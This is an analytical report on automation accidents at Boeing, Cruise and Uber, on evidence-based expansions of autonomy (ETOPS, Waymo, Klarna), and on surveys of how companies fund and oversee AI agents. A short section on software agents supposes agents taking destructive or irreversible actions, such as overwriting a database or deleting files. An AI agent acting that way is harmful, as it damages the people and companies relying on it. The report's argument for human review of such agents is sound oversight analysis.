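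Boeing's clearest financial incentive was to avoid simulator training for pilots. It told airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need a simulator course to fly the MAX. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, required simulator training. By early 2017, Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so such a requirement could cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million. The programme's chief engineer told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

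The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could force the nose down repeatedly. The pilots were the last safeguard, but most of them did not know MCAS existed.

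Boeing employees had several warnings before the aircraft entered service:

- In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds.
- In June 2013, employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact".
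- In 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction.
- In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours, it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed.

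The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after the same kind of failure, killing 157 people.

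The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. It also concluded that economic incentives had made Boeing less open about pilot training and compromised safety. No other investigator in these three cases linked money to safety so directly. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason for caution about how the committee divided the blame, but the contract, emails and simulator result come from company records.

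Avoiding simulator training ended up hurting Boeing itself. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put the company's losses in the billions of dollars. If a disaster would cost Boeing $10 billion, for example, saving $400 million would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of disaster by less than four percentage points. Boeing bore enough of the harm to have a strong reason to be careful, so its decision makers probably underestimated the danger or did not know about it.

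The chief engineer, Michael Teal, told the committee's staff that when he approved the 2016 redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. If that is true, he could not have weighed those risks against the savings. But commercial pressure may still have kept the information from reaching him, since the programme rewarded people for meeting the schedule. Boeing gave Teal himself stock options after the first flight for keeping to the schedule.

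### Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), began offering driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and started charging for them in June 2022. It then expanded to other areas, including some overseas. According to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024), Cruise was part of chief executive Mary Barra's plan to turn GM from a carmaker into a transport company of the future.

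On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after a collision, and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

No safeguard required a person to check the scene before the car moved again. The technology writer Luu's notes on the investigation include a message in which Cruise's chief operating officer told colleagues that the car had moved before it connected to remote staff. Cruise had programmed the car to travel up to 100 feet while pulling over. It stopped sooner only because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which it classified as a sensor fault.

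Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, draws on more than 205,000 documents and interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors. The firm found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on October 3. In those meetings, Cruise staff played or tried to play a video of the whole accident but did not mention the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably prevented officials from seeing the video clearly.

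Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the employees who briefed officials learned of the dragging only while watching the video with the officials. But Quinn Emanuel found that some of the people giving the briefings already knew about it.

That afternoon, according to Luu, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road, and the chief executive and chief operating officer said no. The two executives knew by then that a car might drive on with a person trapped underneath. In their favour, this was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, so a second one was unlikely within days. But the company could have ordered its cars to stay still after any collision until someone had checked the scene.

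On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without a driver. The department accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging, which the department had learned about from another agency. Cruise stopped operating nationwide and recalled 950 driving systems. In December, the Public Utilities Commission ordered the company to show why it should not face sanctions for giving incomplete information and misleading the public. A year later, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. This fits the simplest model of human review, in which an owner cancels a project with poor prospects.

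Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment, poor coordination, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's duty to be open with them. Cruise accepted these conclusions. Welch (2024) noted in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Cruise had paid for the report. The investigators did not interview regulators and were not asked to assess the safety of the cars. They could not show whether plans for expansion or revenue had led Cruise to launch before it had tested enough. They did document pressure over the company's reputation, as its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact.

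### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It describes how departures from a rule come to look safe because they have not caused an accident. The original example is NASA's tolerance of eroded seals before the Challenger disaster.

In Vaughan's account, years of pressure over schedules and budgets changed what seemed reasonable to NASA's managers. They mostly followed procedure, and she did not think they had knowingly risked lives to meet a schedule. Her idea is hard to disprove because such a change involves no deliberate choice that investigators could look for. A fair test would be to look for a rule, repeated departures from it, and signs that people found the lack of accidents reassuring.

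Uber's supervision of its operators comes close to passing that test. The company banned phone use and could enforce the ban with cameras, but supervisors usually checked the footage only after someone had reported a problem. Earlier on the fatal trip, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. The company's accident record also looked good. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

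Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. By the rule of three, even that many runs without a death would be compatible with a rate as high as about one death per 17,000 runs. Any runs before autumn 2017 had a second person on board, so they provided little evidence that one operator was enough. But removing the second operator was a single deliberate decision, which gradual drift does not explain.

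The idea fits the design of the 737 MAX less well. The aircraft had not yet flown when the test pilot reported a catastrophic result in 2012, so no run of safe flights could have made the danger look acceptable. A better example is a cockpit alert that should have warned pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, and planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw this as concealment, because Boeing had told neither the FAA nor its customers.

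A safe landing can hide a danger, as it did the day before the Lion Air crash. MCAS forced down the nose of the plane that would crash, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop it. The captain reported several warning messages but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know how their colleagues had saved the plane.

The design of Cruise's cars shows little sign of normalization of deviance. The car that dragged the pedestrian was following its programming, so no rule had gradually come to be ignored. The better explanation is that Cruise's testing had missed a rare situation. Its five million miles without a pedestrian injury were evidence of how often its cars hit people, but not of what a car would do with someone underneath it, because that had not happened before.

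### Were disappointing returns the cause?

| Link in the claim | Uber | Boeing | Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns fell short | Not among the NTSB's findings | No sign of it: the MAX was Boeing's best-selling jet | Outside Quinn Emanuel's task |
| The company expected to gain from less human involvement | Yes: more test cars on the road | Yes: lower training costs for airlines | Probably: paid rides without drivers |
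| It gave software more freedom | Yes: one operator instead of two | Yes: software that could override pilots | Yes: cars that moved after a crash without human approval |
| It went beyond what testing supported | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The evidence is strong for the later links and weak for the first. Boeing's case supports the broader claim that commercial pressure can reduce safety margins, but the pressure came from a strong rival and from promises Boeing had made to win orders. Uber's self-driving division had a large staff and no paying passengers in its test cars, so its managers may have felt pressure to show progress. The NTSB focused on preventing similar accidents and did not examine the division's finances.

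Even when investigators document commercial pressure, they seldom separate its effects from those of poor engineering. One way to separate them is to check whether anyone gave a commercial reason for omitting a particular safeguard. Uber gave one for removing the second operator. Boeing's managers rejected a backup speed indicator in 2013 because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing also persuaded the FAA, partly by citing the expense, to exempt the MAX from a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. The committee thought this system might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

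Other decisions had technical explanations. Uber delayed emergency braking because of false alarms and switched off Volvo's system because of interference. The committee criticised Boeing for relying on one sensor, but did not report in its main findings that anyone chose that design to save money. Engineers with unlimited time and funds might have made some of the same mistakes.

### The problem of choosing cases by outcome

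These cases are well known because they ended badly, which makes them a poor guide to how often commercial pressure causes harm. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 automation projects are under heavy commercial pressure, and 1% of projects end in disaster whether or not they are under pressure. Investigators would study about ten disasters and find heavy pressure in about eight of them, even though it had caused none. To find out whether pressure matters, they would also need to know how many projects under pressure ended safely.

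Hindsight makes the problem worse, because the warnings investigators find in the records after a crash look more important than they did at the time. Successful aircraft programmes also have deadlines, worried engineers and rejected proposals, but nobody publishes 600,000 pages of their records. Luu similarly argues that the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned at Cruise is normal in the technology industry, and probably more open than at most large technology companies. If so, that conduct cannot by itself explain why Cruise had a serious accident, but it may create danger at many companies that have so far been luckier.

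A fairer comparison would include companies that faced similar pressure and kept their safeguards. In one small example, Cruise was using two people in its test cars when Uber used one. Both companies were racing to develop the same technology, so competition alone did not force Uber's decision to use one person. Waymo's robotaxis and long-range flights by twin-engine airliners offer longer histories for comparison.

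Cases chosen because they ended in accidents can still disprove some general claims. The Boeing case shows that a large, established company may leave out safeguards even when an accident would cost it far more than the omission saved. It also shows that an experienced regulator can approve a system without anyone having tested its most dangerous failure.

### What carries over to software agents

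The findings about human attention apply most directly to AI agents. Research that the NTSB cites describes older parallels to approval fatigue in industrial control, air traffic control and aviation. A company that asks each employee to supervise twice as many agents makes a choice much like Uber's, because it gets more work done by giving each machine less attention.

Boeing analysed an earlier version of MCAS, then gave the software more power without repeating the analysis. Companies can make the same mistake with an AI agent if they connect it to a payment system or replace its underlying model without testing it again. Tests of an agent that could only draft payments do not show that it can safely send them. The pilots also did not know about MCAS, and employees similarly cannot correct an agent if they do not know which actions it can take.

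Cruise's accident shows the danger of letting a system continue after something has gone wrong. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. Similarly, an agent that tries to repair a damaged database may overwrite the data needed to restore it. Requiring an agent to stop and ask after an unexpected error would take less work than reviewing every action, and would focus people's attention where it is most likely to help.

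Unlike cars and aircraft, software agents can often wait before acting. Uber's operator had seconds to respond, and a driverless car cannot pause in the middle of a junction until someone answers a message. An agent can usually hold a payment or a deletion for an hour. Companies can also keep backups and undo many mistakes. Review before an irreversible action is therefore more practical for many agents than it was for Uber or Boeing.

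A company can run thousands of copies of an AI agent in an isolated computer system without endangering anyone, while Uber had to test on public roads to learn how its cars handled real traffic. Running only a few tests is therefore harder to excuse for an agent. But Uber's car was driving a mapped 11.2-mile loop, whereas a general-purpose agent may face a new task every hour, sometimes with an attacker trying to mislead it, so success on one set of tasks is weaker evidence of success on the next.

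The pedestrians and airline passengers in these cases had no say in how much control the software had. But when an AI agent deletes a company's files, the victim is often the customer that chose the agent's settings, and that customer has a direct reason to be careful. This is less true when the agent handles other people's money or medical records, because the people who could lose most may not know an agent is involved.

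## Cases where autonomy was widened on evidence or withdrawn

Airlines flying twin-engine jets over oceans, Waymo with its robotaxis, and the payments company Klarna with its customer-service assistant all stood to gain financially from relying more on machines. Comparing them with Uber, Boeing and Cruise is useful because accident reports do not show how often companies under commercial pressure keep their safeguards or restore them in time.

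### Twin-engine flights over oceans

An airliner with two engines usually burns less fuel than one with three or four, but has less in reserve if an engine stops. From 1953, US rules kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport. Regulators call longer flights ETOPS, now short for "extended operations". Although ETOPS does not hand control from people to software, it raises a question similar to the one raised by an AI agent's autonomy: how far may a machine go from its fallback before someone has shown that it is reliable enough?

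According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, a Boeing 767 flown by the airline TWA burned 7,000 pounds less fuel per hour than a three-engine Lockheed TriStar on the same route. TWA spent $2.6 million on each of its 767s to qualify them for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. The FAA (2007) wrote of "increasing pressure from the airline industry" to relax this time limit, and it did so in steps.

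| Year | Maximum time from an airport | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 75 minutes, in the Caribbean | Individual exemption from the 60-minute rule |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | Service experience and reliable systems; the 1988 circular put the engine standard at about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, and normally a year of flying at 120 minutes |
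| 2000 | 207 minutes, in the North Pacific | Existing 180-minute approval, and only when weather or airport conditions prevented a 180-minute route |
| 2007 | Beyond 180 minutes in more regions | Further requirements, such as a satellite voice link |

An aircraft type normally needed 250,000 engine-hours in service before the FAA would judge its shutdown rate. If the rate was good enough for 120 minutes but not for 180, the manufacturer had to show that planned corrections would bring it down to 0.02.

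A simplified calculation shows why twin-engine aircraft needed more reliable engines to fly further from an airport. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one of the two engines stops in a given hour is one in 10,000. The chance that the other stops during a two-hour diversion is also one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, an aircraft would lose both engines about once in 100 million flight hours. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, it would lose both about once in 400 million flight hours, even with a three-hour diversion.

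The FAA's thresholds make its evidence look more conclusive than it was. Five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours give a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.042. If 0.02 was the highest tolerable rate, an aircraft that only just qualified had a safety margin of about 0.5. To reach a margin of 1, a type could have had at most one shutdown in those hours. By the strict standard used for AI agents in earlier sections, even this careful programme could have granted some permissions too early.

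Part of its protection came after approval, when the FAA kept tracking each type's shutdown rate across the world fleet and could order corrections or withdraw permission if the rate rose. The FAA was more lenient with individual airlines, because a single shutdown could put a fleet of ten aircraft above a limit of 0.01 for a whole year. The agency said it would investigate the causes before reducing an airline's permitted distance.

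Twin-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the engine shutdown rate fell to 0.01 or lower, half the rate the FAA had once thought achievable. The FAA credited much of this improvement to the design and maintenance work that ETOPS required. Commercial pressure favoured safety in this case because airlines and manufacturers could reach profitable routes only by making engines more reliable.

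The FAA has not always required a stronger service record before approving extended operations. Its *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) records that it granted the 207-minute limit "at the request of the industry", and the criteria did not require a lower engine shutdown rate than the 180-minute limit did. The FAA also approved the Boeing 777 without the usual service experience. Boeing instead had to show that the aircraft did not repeat design flaws found in earlier ones, pass more demanding ground and flight tests, and run a system for finding and correcting problems before and after certification. Good tests can therefore replace some service experience if the people who design them know which failures to look for.

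Shutdown rates also did not account for the important danger of running out of fuel. In 1983 and 2001, twin-engine airliners landed without power after running out, the first because of a loading error and the second because of a leak. Both engines depend on the same fuel, so their failures were not independent and the calculation above did not apply. The FAA called the safe landings "extremely lucky" and in 2007 required a low-fuel warning early enough for the plane to divert.

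### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an announcement by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS is a US research body funded by insurers. The annual mileages below come from the study behind that announcement, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), and the totals come from Waymo.

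| City | Driverless miles in the launch year | Driverless miles in 2024 | Total by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 74,000 | 20.9 million | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco | 70,000 | 13.5 million | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 140,000 | 5.0 million | 67.1 million |

Including Austin and Atlanta, Waymo's total was 271.3 million miles. Waymo also kept human supervisors in some cars after removing them from others. IIHS thought a person might have reported 89 of Waymo's crashes between 2021 and 2024 to the police, and 25 of those happened under supervision.

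The small first stages limited the harm a mistaken decision could do. Human drivers would have about 0.14 injury crashes in 74,000 miles, at the rate Waymo now uses for Phoenix. Even if the cars had been ten times as dangerous, Waymo could have expected only one or two such crashes that year.

The same small numbers meant that driverless miles could not show whether the cars were safe. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 1.5 million miles in Phoenix without an injury crash to show that it did better than human drivers there, and 30 million without a serious-injury crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) was the first study to draw statistical conclusions about serious crashes. It covered 56.7 million miles and appeared five years after the Phoenix launch. Waymo had already driven almost 40 million driverless miles in 2024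 alone.

Waymo therefore had to base its original decision on other evidence. Waymo says it uses tests and approval rules to decide whether a version of its software is safe enough to release, then uses crash data to check that process later. If the evidence was weak in 2020, Waymo removed the drivers too early, however well the cars did afterwards. The later record makes it more likely that Waymo's process was sound, but cannot prove it.

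Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, compared 127 million of Waymo's driverless miles with human driving in the same places and at the same times. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with any injury (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer in which an airbag deployed (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%). The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted the study after peer review, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

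Matching the time of day matters because the share of Waymo's driving done overnight is four times the average person's, and human crash rates are highest then. By this estimate, Waymo's cars avoided 359 injury crashes, more than half of which would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Human drivers at those hours include drunk and exhausted people, so the result does not show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers.

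Waymo's researchers carried out the study, and they had to choose how to count unreported crashes by human drivers. In its figures to June 2026, which use a similar method, the company raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the 32% that people fail to report. Without that adjustment, Waymo's advantage would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

Insurance claims offer a check that does not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, Waymo had 86% and 90% fewer.

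Teoh and colleagues work independently of Waymo, though they used its mileage figures. They read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. On that basis, Waymo's crash rate from 2021 to 2024 was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The method is subjective, and Streetsblog USA (2026) noted that inconsistent police reporting might explain the San Francisco figure. Still, the gap between cities is a reason not to assume that a good record in one city will carry over to another.

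These comparisons count crashes and insurance claims, so they leave out traffic violations that lead to neither. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

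### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, introduced an AI customer-service assistant built with OpenAI's technology. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 full-time staff and expected it to add $40 million to profit that year. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that conversations took under two minutes instead of 11.

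In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring people for customer service again. He said it had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

Klarna restored a human fallback but kept its assistant, which continued to take on more work. In November 2025 the company estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million.

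At the first month's volume, the expected gain was about $1.45 per conversation. If losing a customer costs Klarna, say, $100, the gain disappears once the assistant drives away one more customer per 69 conversations than human staff would. Average satisfaction and speed in a single month could not rule that out, because customers with difficult problems are a minority and may take months to leave.

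Klarna's chief executive said the company had given too much weight to cost when deciding how much work to give the assistant, which supports part of the claim about commercial pressure. But the failures were mostly small and reversible, Klarna stood to lose the customers it served badly, and it could fix the problem by hiring people.

### What differed from the accident cases

The FAA, Waymo and Klarna could all count some kind of failure. Engine shutdowns were especially useful to count because crews notice them and they happened often enough to measure. Uber had the footage to count its operators' lapses but made little use of it. Counting one kind of failure does not help much if the dangerous failure is of another kind. Cruise's crash record, for example, could not show what its car would do with a person underneath it. The two airliners that ran out of fuel and Klarna's early satisfaction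 scores show the same limitation.

ETOPS also had an outside party, the FAA, that could refuse permission. The FAA set a numerical limit in advance and tracked engine shutdowns across every airline's fleet. But it also approved the 737 MAX, and agreed to a change in the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had redesigned MCAS. A regulator's power to refuse does little good if the company controls what the regulator knows. A good result doesn't always require a strict regulator, either. Waymo launched its public driverless service in Arizona a year after the NTSB had criticised the state's lax oversight of Uber's tests.

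In the better cases, the firms themselves stood to lose from failure. Klarna risked losing customers, and Waymo had seen a fatal crash damage Uber's programme before it launched its own service. Boeing also had a lot to lose, but that helps only when the people making the decision know about the danger.

Waymo spent 11 years on development before it opened its driverless service to the public, and having the money to wait seems to have mattered. But Cruise also had a wealthy owner, General Motors, and still expanded before it had dealt with a rare but foreseeable situation. Airlines needed less patience of their own because the FAA normally required a year at 120 minutes before it would approve 180, so no airline could gain much by skipping the wait. This resembles the common rule in Gan's model of an AI race, in which companies accept delay more easily when their rivals must accept it too.

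None of the four conditions is enough by itself, and there are too few cases to show which combination would be. The clearest difference between the better cases and Boeing's is that unfavourable results changed the company's plans. An engine type with too many shutdowns did not qualify for longer flights, and complaints about quality led Klarna to hire people. Boeing's programme went ahead despite its test pilot's alarming result in the simulator. A company can pursue savings without letting them determine whether an expansion continues if it sets a limit before testing and gives someone the authority to stop the expansion when the agent exceeds that limit.

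These cases provide less evidence about disappointing returns, because airlines' wish to save fuel and Klarna's wish to save on staff don't show that earlier automation had failed to pay off. They do show that firms can respond to commercial pressure by collecting evidence or restoring safeguards. Like the accidents, however, they are a poor guide to how often that happens, because they are well known for how they turned out.

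Waymo and Cruise would make a better test, since both ran driverless cars in San Francisco under the same state regulators and had rich parent companies, but outsiders cannot compare their safety properly. IIHS found 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that a person might have reported to the police, but could not calculate a crash rate because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes other operators by comparing the types of crash they have, which cannot show how often they crash.

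## Surveys of companies that buy AI

Accident investigators and regulators rarely ask whether automation had produced a return before a company came to rely on it more. Managers answer that question directly in surveys. Large consultancies ran most of the 2026 surveys and also sell advice on making AI profitable, so they benefit from a finding that returns are poor but good management can fix them. The answers are executives' estimates rather than audited figures.

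### Are buyers' returns weak?

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy McKinsey of 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations. In May and June 2026, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their company's operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. About 6% were "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and called its value significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them more productive in their own work.

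Saving employees' time raises profit only if the company sells more or spends less, for example on salaries. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's survey respondents thought AI would shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had contributed to a decline.

A survey of chief executives by the accounting and consulting firm PwC had similar results. According to ITPro's *CEOs are fed up with poor returns on investment from AI*, 56% had seen no significant financial benefit from AI. A third had gained either revenue or cost savings, and one in eight had gained both.

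KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) asked 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries which of six phases best described their company's progress with AI. 7% chose "established ROI" (return on investment), while 76% agreed that AI was delivering meaningful business value. Leaders whose company earned a good return but was still spreading AI to new departments could reasonably have chosen the phase before, "driving adoption", which 22% chose. The 7% therefore probably understates how many companies profit from AI, and the 76% probably overstates it because better decisions or saved time also counted as value.

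Some AI projects that have not yet produced a return may still do so, and many companies expect to wait years. Deloitte's *AI ROI* surveyed 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East in August and September 2025. Most said a typical AI project took two to four years to produce a return, and only 6% said it took less than a year. Deloitte contrasted this with seven to 12 months for technology investments in general, a benchmark from Amazon's cloud business, which sells such technology. Among companies already using agents, 10% reported a significant return, half expected returns within three years, and another third expected them to take three to five years.

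Bain & Company's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* comes closest to measuring disappointment, because it compares savings with targets. Bain surveyed 951 companies with revenue above $100 million and finished in April 2026, according to Carrier Management (2026). The most common target was to cut costs by 11% to 20%, which 37% of companies set. Nearly 40% of those that measured the result had saved 10% or less. A quarter of companies had aimed no higher than that, so the shortfall was smaller than it appears. The savings also came from automation in general, including older software that follows fixed rules, so they don't show how much AI agents saved.

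Discussions of poor returns on AI still often cite a 95% figure from a 2025 report by NANDA, an initiative at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. NANDA reported that about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots had produced rapid revenue growth and that most of the other 95% had little or no measurable effect on profit. According to Slashdot's *MIT Report*, the researchers used 150 interviews, a survey of 350 employees and an analysis of 300 public AI deployments. Companies choose which deployments to make public, so the 300 were not a random sample, and few employees know how a pilot affected profit. Rapid revenue growth is also the wrong measure of success for projects meant to cut costs.

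The claim has also changed as it has been repeated. ITPro reported that 95% of organisations had received no return, which is different from 95% of pilots failing. If every company ran 20 pilots and one succeeded, 95% of pilots would fail but every company would have a success. The pilots also used much weaker models than those available in late 2026, so the figure is now of historical interest.

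In the newer surveys, most companies cannot yet point to a large effect of AI on profit, and many had expected more, but a substantial minority report a gain.

### Bigger budgets and the case for autonomy

Low savings from AI have not stopped most companies from spending more on it. Bain & Company found that 90% were increasing their budgets, this time for agents with more autonomy. The Decoder's *Bain study finds companies miss AI savings targets* applies the 90% to all companies, while PitchBook's *40% of executives thought AI could save up to 20%* applies it only to those whose AI underdelivered. Even if the 90% covers all companies, at least three-quarters of those with low savings must be raising their budgets, provided the companies that measured their savings are typical.

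A company can spend a bigger AI budget on better data, more tests or more reviewers instead of more autonomy. Chief executives also seem willing to wait for returns. In a survey by the consultancy BCG, 94% said they would keep investing at current or higher levels even if AI did not pay off in the next year.

The managers below them may have less time to show results. CIO Dive reported that US technology leaders thought failing to produce results could affect their job security. The share of leaders in KPMG's survey who expressed "great concern" about showing value to investors or the board rose from 19% to 24% between the first and second quarters of 2026.

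These managers have a reason to want less human review. Bain & Company found that only 7% of companies had fully autonomous agents in live use. Another 32% let agents work within limits and pass difficult cases to a person, and 38% required human approval. Bain warned that this level of autonomy is often lower than companies assumed when they justified the investment. Suppose a company expects an agent to save $5 on each of 100,000 invoices, or $500,000 a year. If staff have to check 60,000 of them at $4 each, the saving falls to $260,000. The manager can then lower the forecast or have staff check fewer invoices.

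In its study, Bain & Company recommends being honest about the numbers instead of rushing to full autonomy, and considers human oversight of consequential decisions right for now. The Decoder's headline about the study blamed missed targets on humans who "keep getting in the way". A manager who read only the headline might well conclude that human checks should be removed.

The way companies pay for agents could add to the pressure. In the same survey, 44% of respondents planned to fund generative AI and agents with savings from earlier automation. If those savings fall short, the next project will have less money, and a company that is short of money may drop review when returns are poor.

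So far, however, companies that missed their savings targets give agents less autonomy than companies that met them. Of the companies that missed their targets, 38% had agents that worked within limits or with full autonomy, compared with 50% of those that met them. If missing a target led companies to give agents more autonomy, we might expect the reverse.

This comparison counts against the claim but cannot refute it. Autonomy may have produced the savings, because unreviewed work costs less. Companies with simple tasks and well-organised data may find it easier to save money and to trust an agent. The disappointed companies may also be catching up. If their share had risen from 20% to 38% in a year while the successful companies' share stayed at 50%, the claim could still be right.

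McKinsey's high performers also combine good returns with wide use of agents. Tinkoff and colleagues found that they were more than three times as likely as others to be using agents beyond pilots in most parts of the business. They were also more likely to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output. Such a rule does not always mean more review, since it can exempt some outputs from checks. There were only 92 high performers, so their percentages could be off by about ten points in either direction.

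Among all companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while among smaller companies it stayed at 22%. The share of respondents reporting an effect on profit did not change, but the large companies that expanded their use of agents could all have been among those already making a profit from AI. These figures therefore don't establish that large companies expanded their use of agents despite poor returns.

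### Cutting back on agents

Many companies have responded to high costs by slowing down. KPMG asked leaders whether they had questioned, delayed or scaled back AI agents because expected costs began to outweigh the value. PPC Land (2026) gives the answers in full:

| Response | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| Scaled back or narrowed a deployment | 24% |
| Delayed or paused further rollout | 25% |
| Questioned the decision but did not change course | 22% |
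| Costs and value remained aligned | 24% |
| Had not deployed agents | 5% |

The top two rows make up the 49% that KPMG reported as having delayed or scaled back. The question covered only cutbacks made because of cost, so it would miss a company that withdrew an agent because it was unsafe.

Usage-based pricing can make long unsupervised runs expensive, so pressure to save money can also limit autonomy. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their company's use of AI. Tinkoff and colleagues note that companies' token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen. High performers reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as others did, so a cutback does not always mean poor returns.

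Companies that cut back on AI agents don't necessarily supervise the remaining ones more closely. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), based on a survey of 204 leaders of large US companies, found that the share deploying agents barely changed between the first two quarters of 2026, from 55% to 53%, while the share coordinating several agents across workflows doubled from 9% to 18%.

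In KPMG's US surveys, the share of leaders who required people to check agents' output rose from 22% in early 2025 to 63% a year later, according to the wiki stateofai.pages.dev. This is the clearest sign in any of the surveys that human review has increased, but part of the rise may come from companies that had no agents to check in early 2025.

The communications software company Sinch found that 74% of large enterprises had rolled back AI agents, 62% had agents in production, and 98% were increasing their investment in AI, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*. At least 36% must therefore have rolled back some agents while running others.

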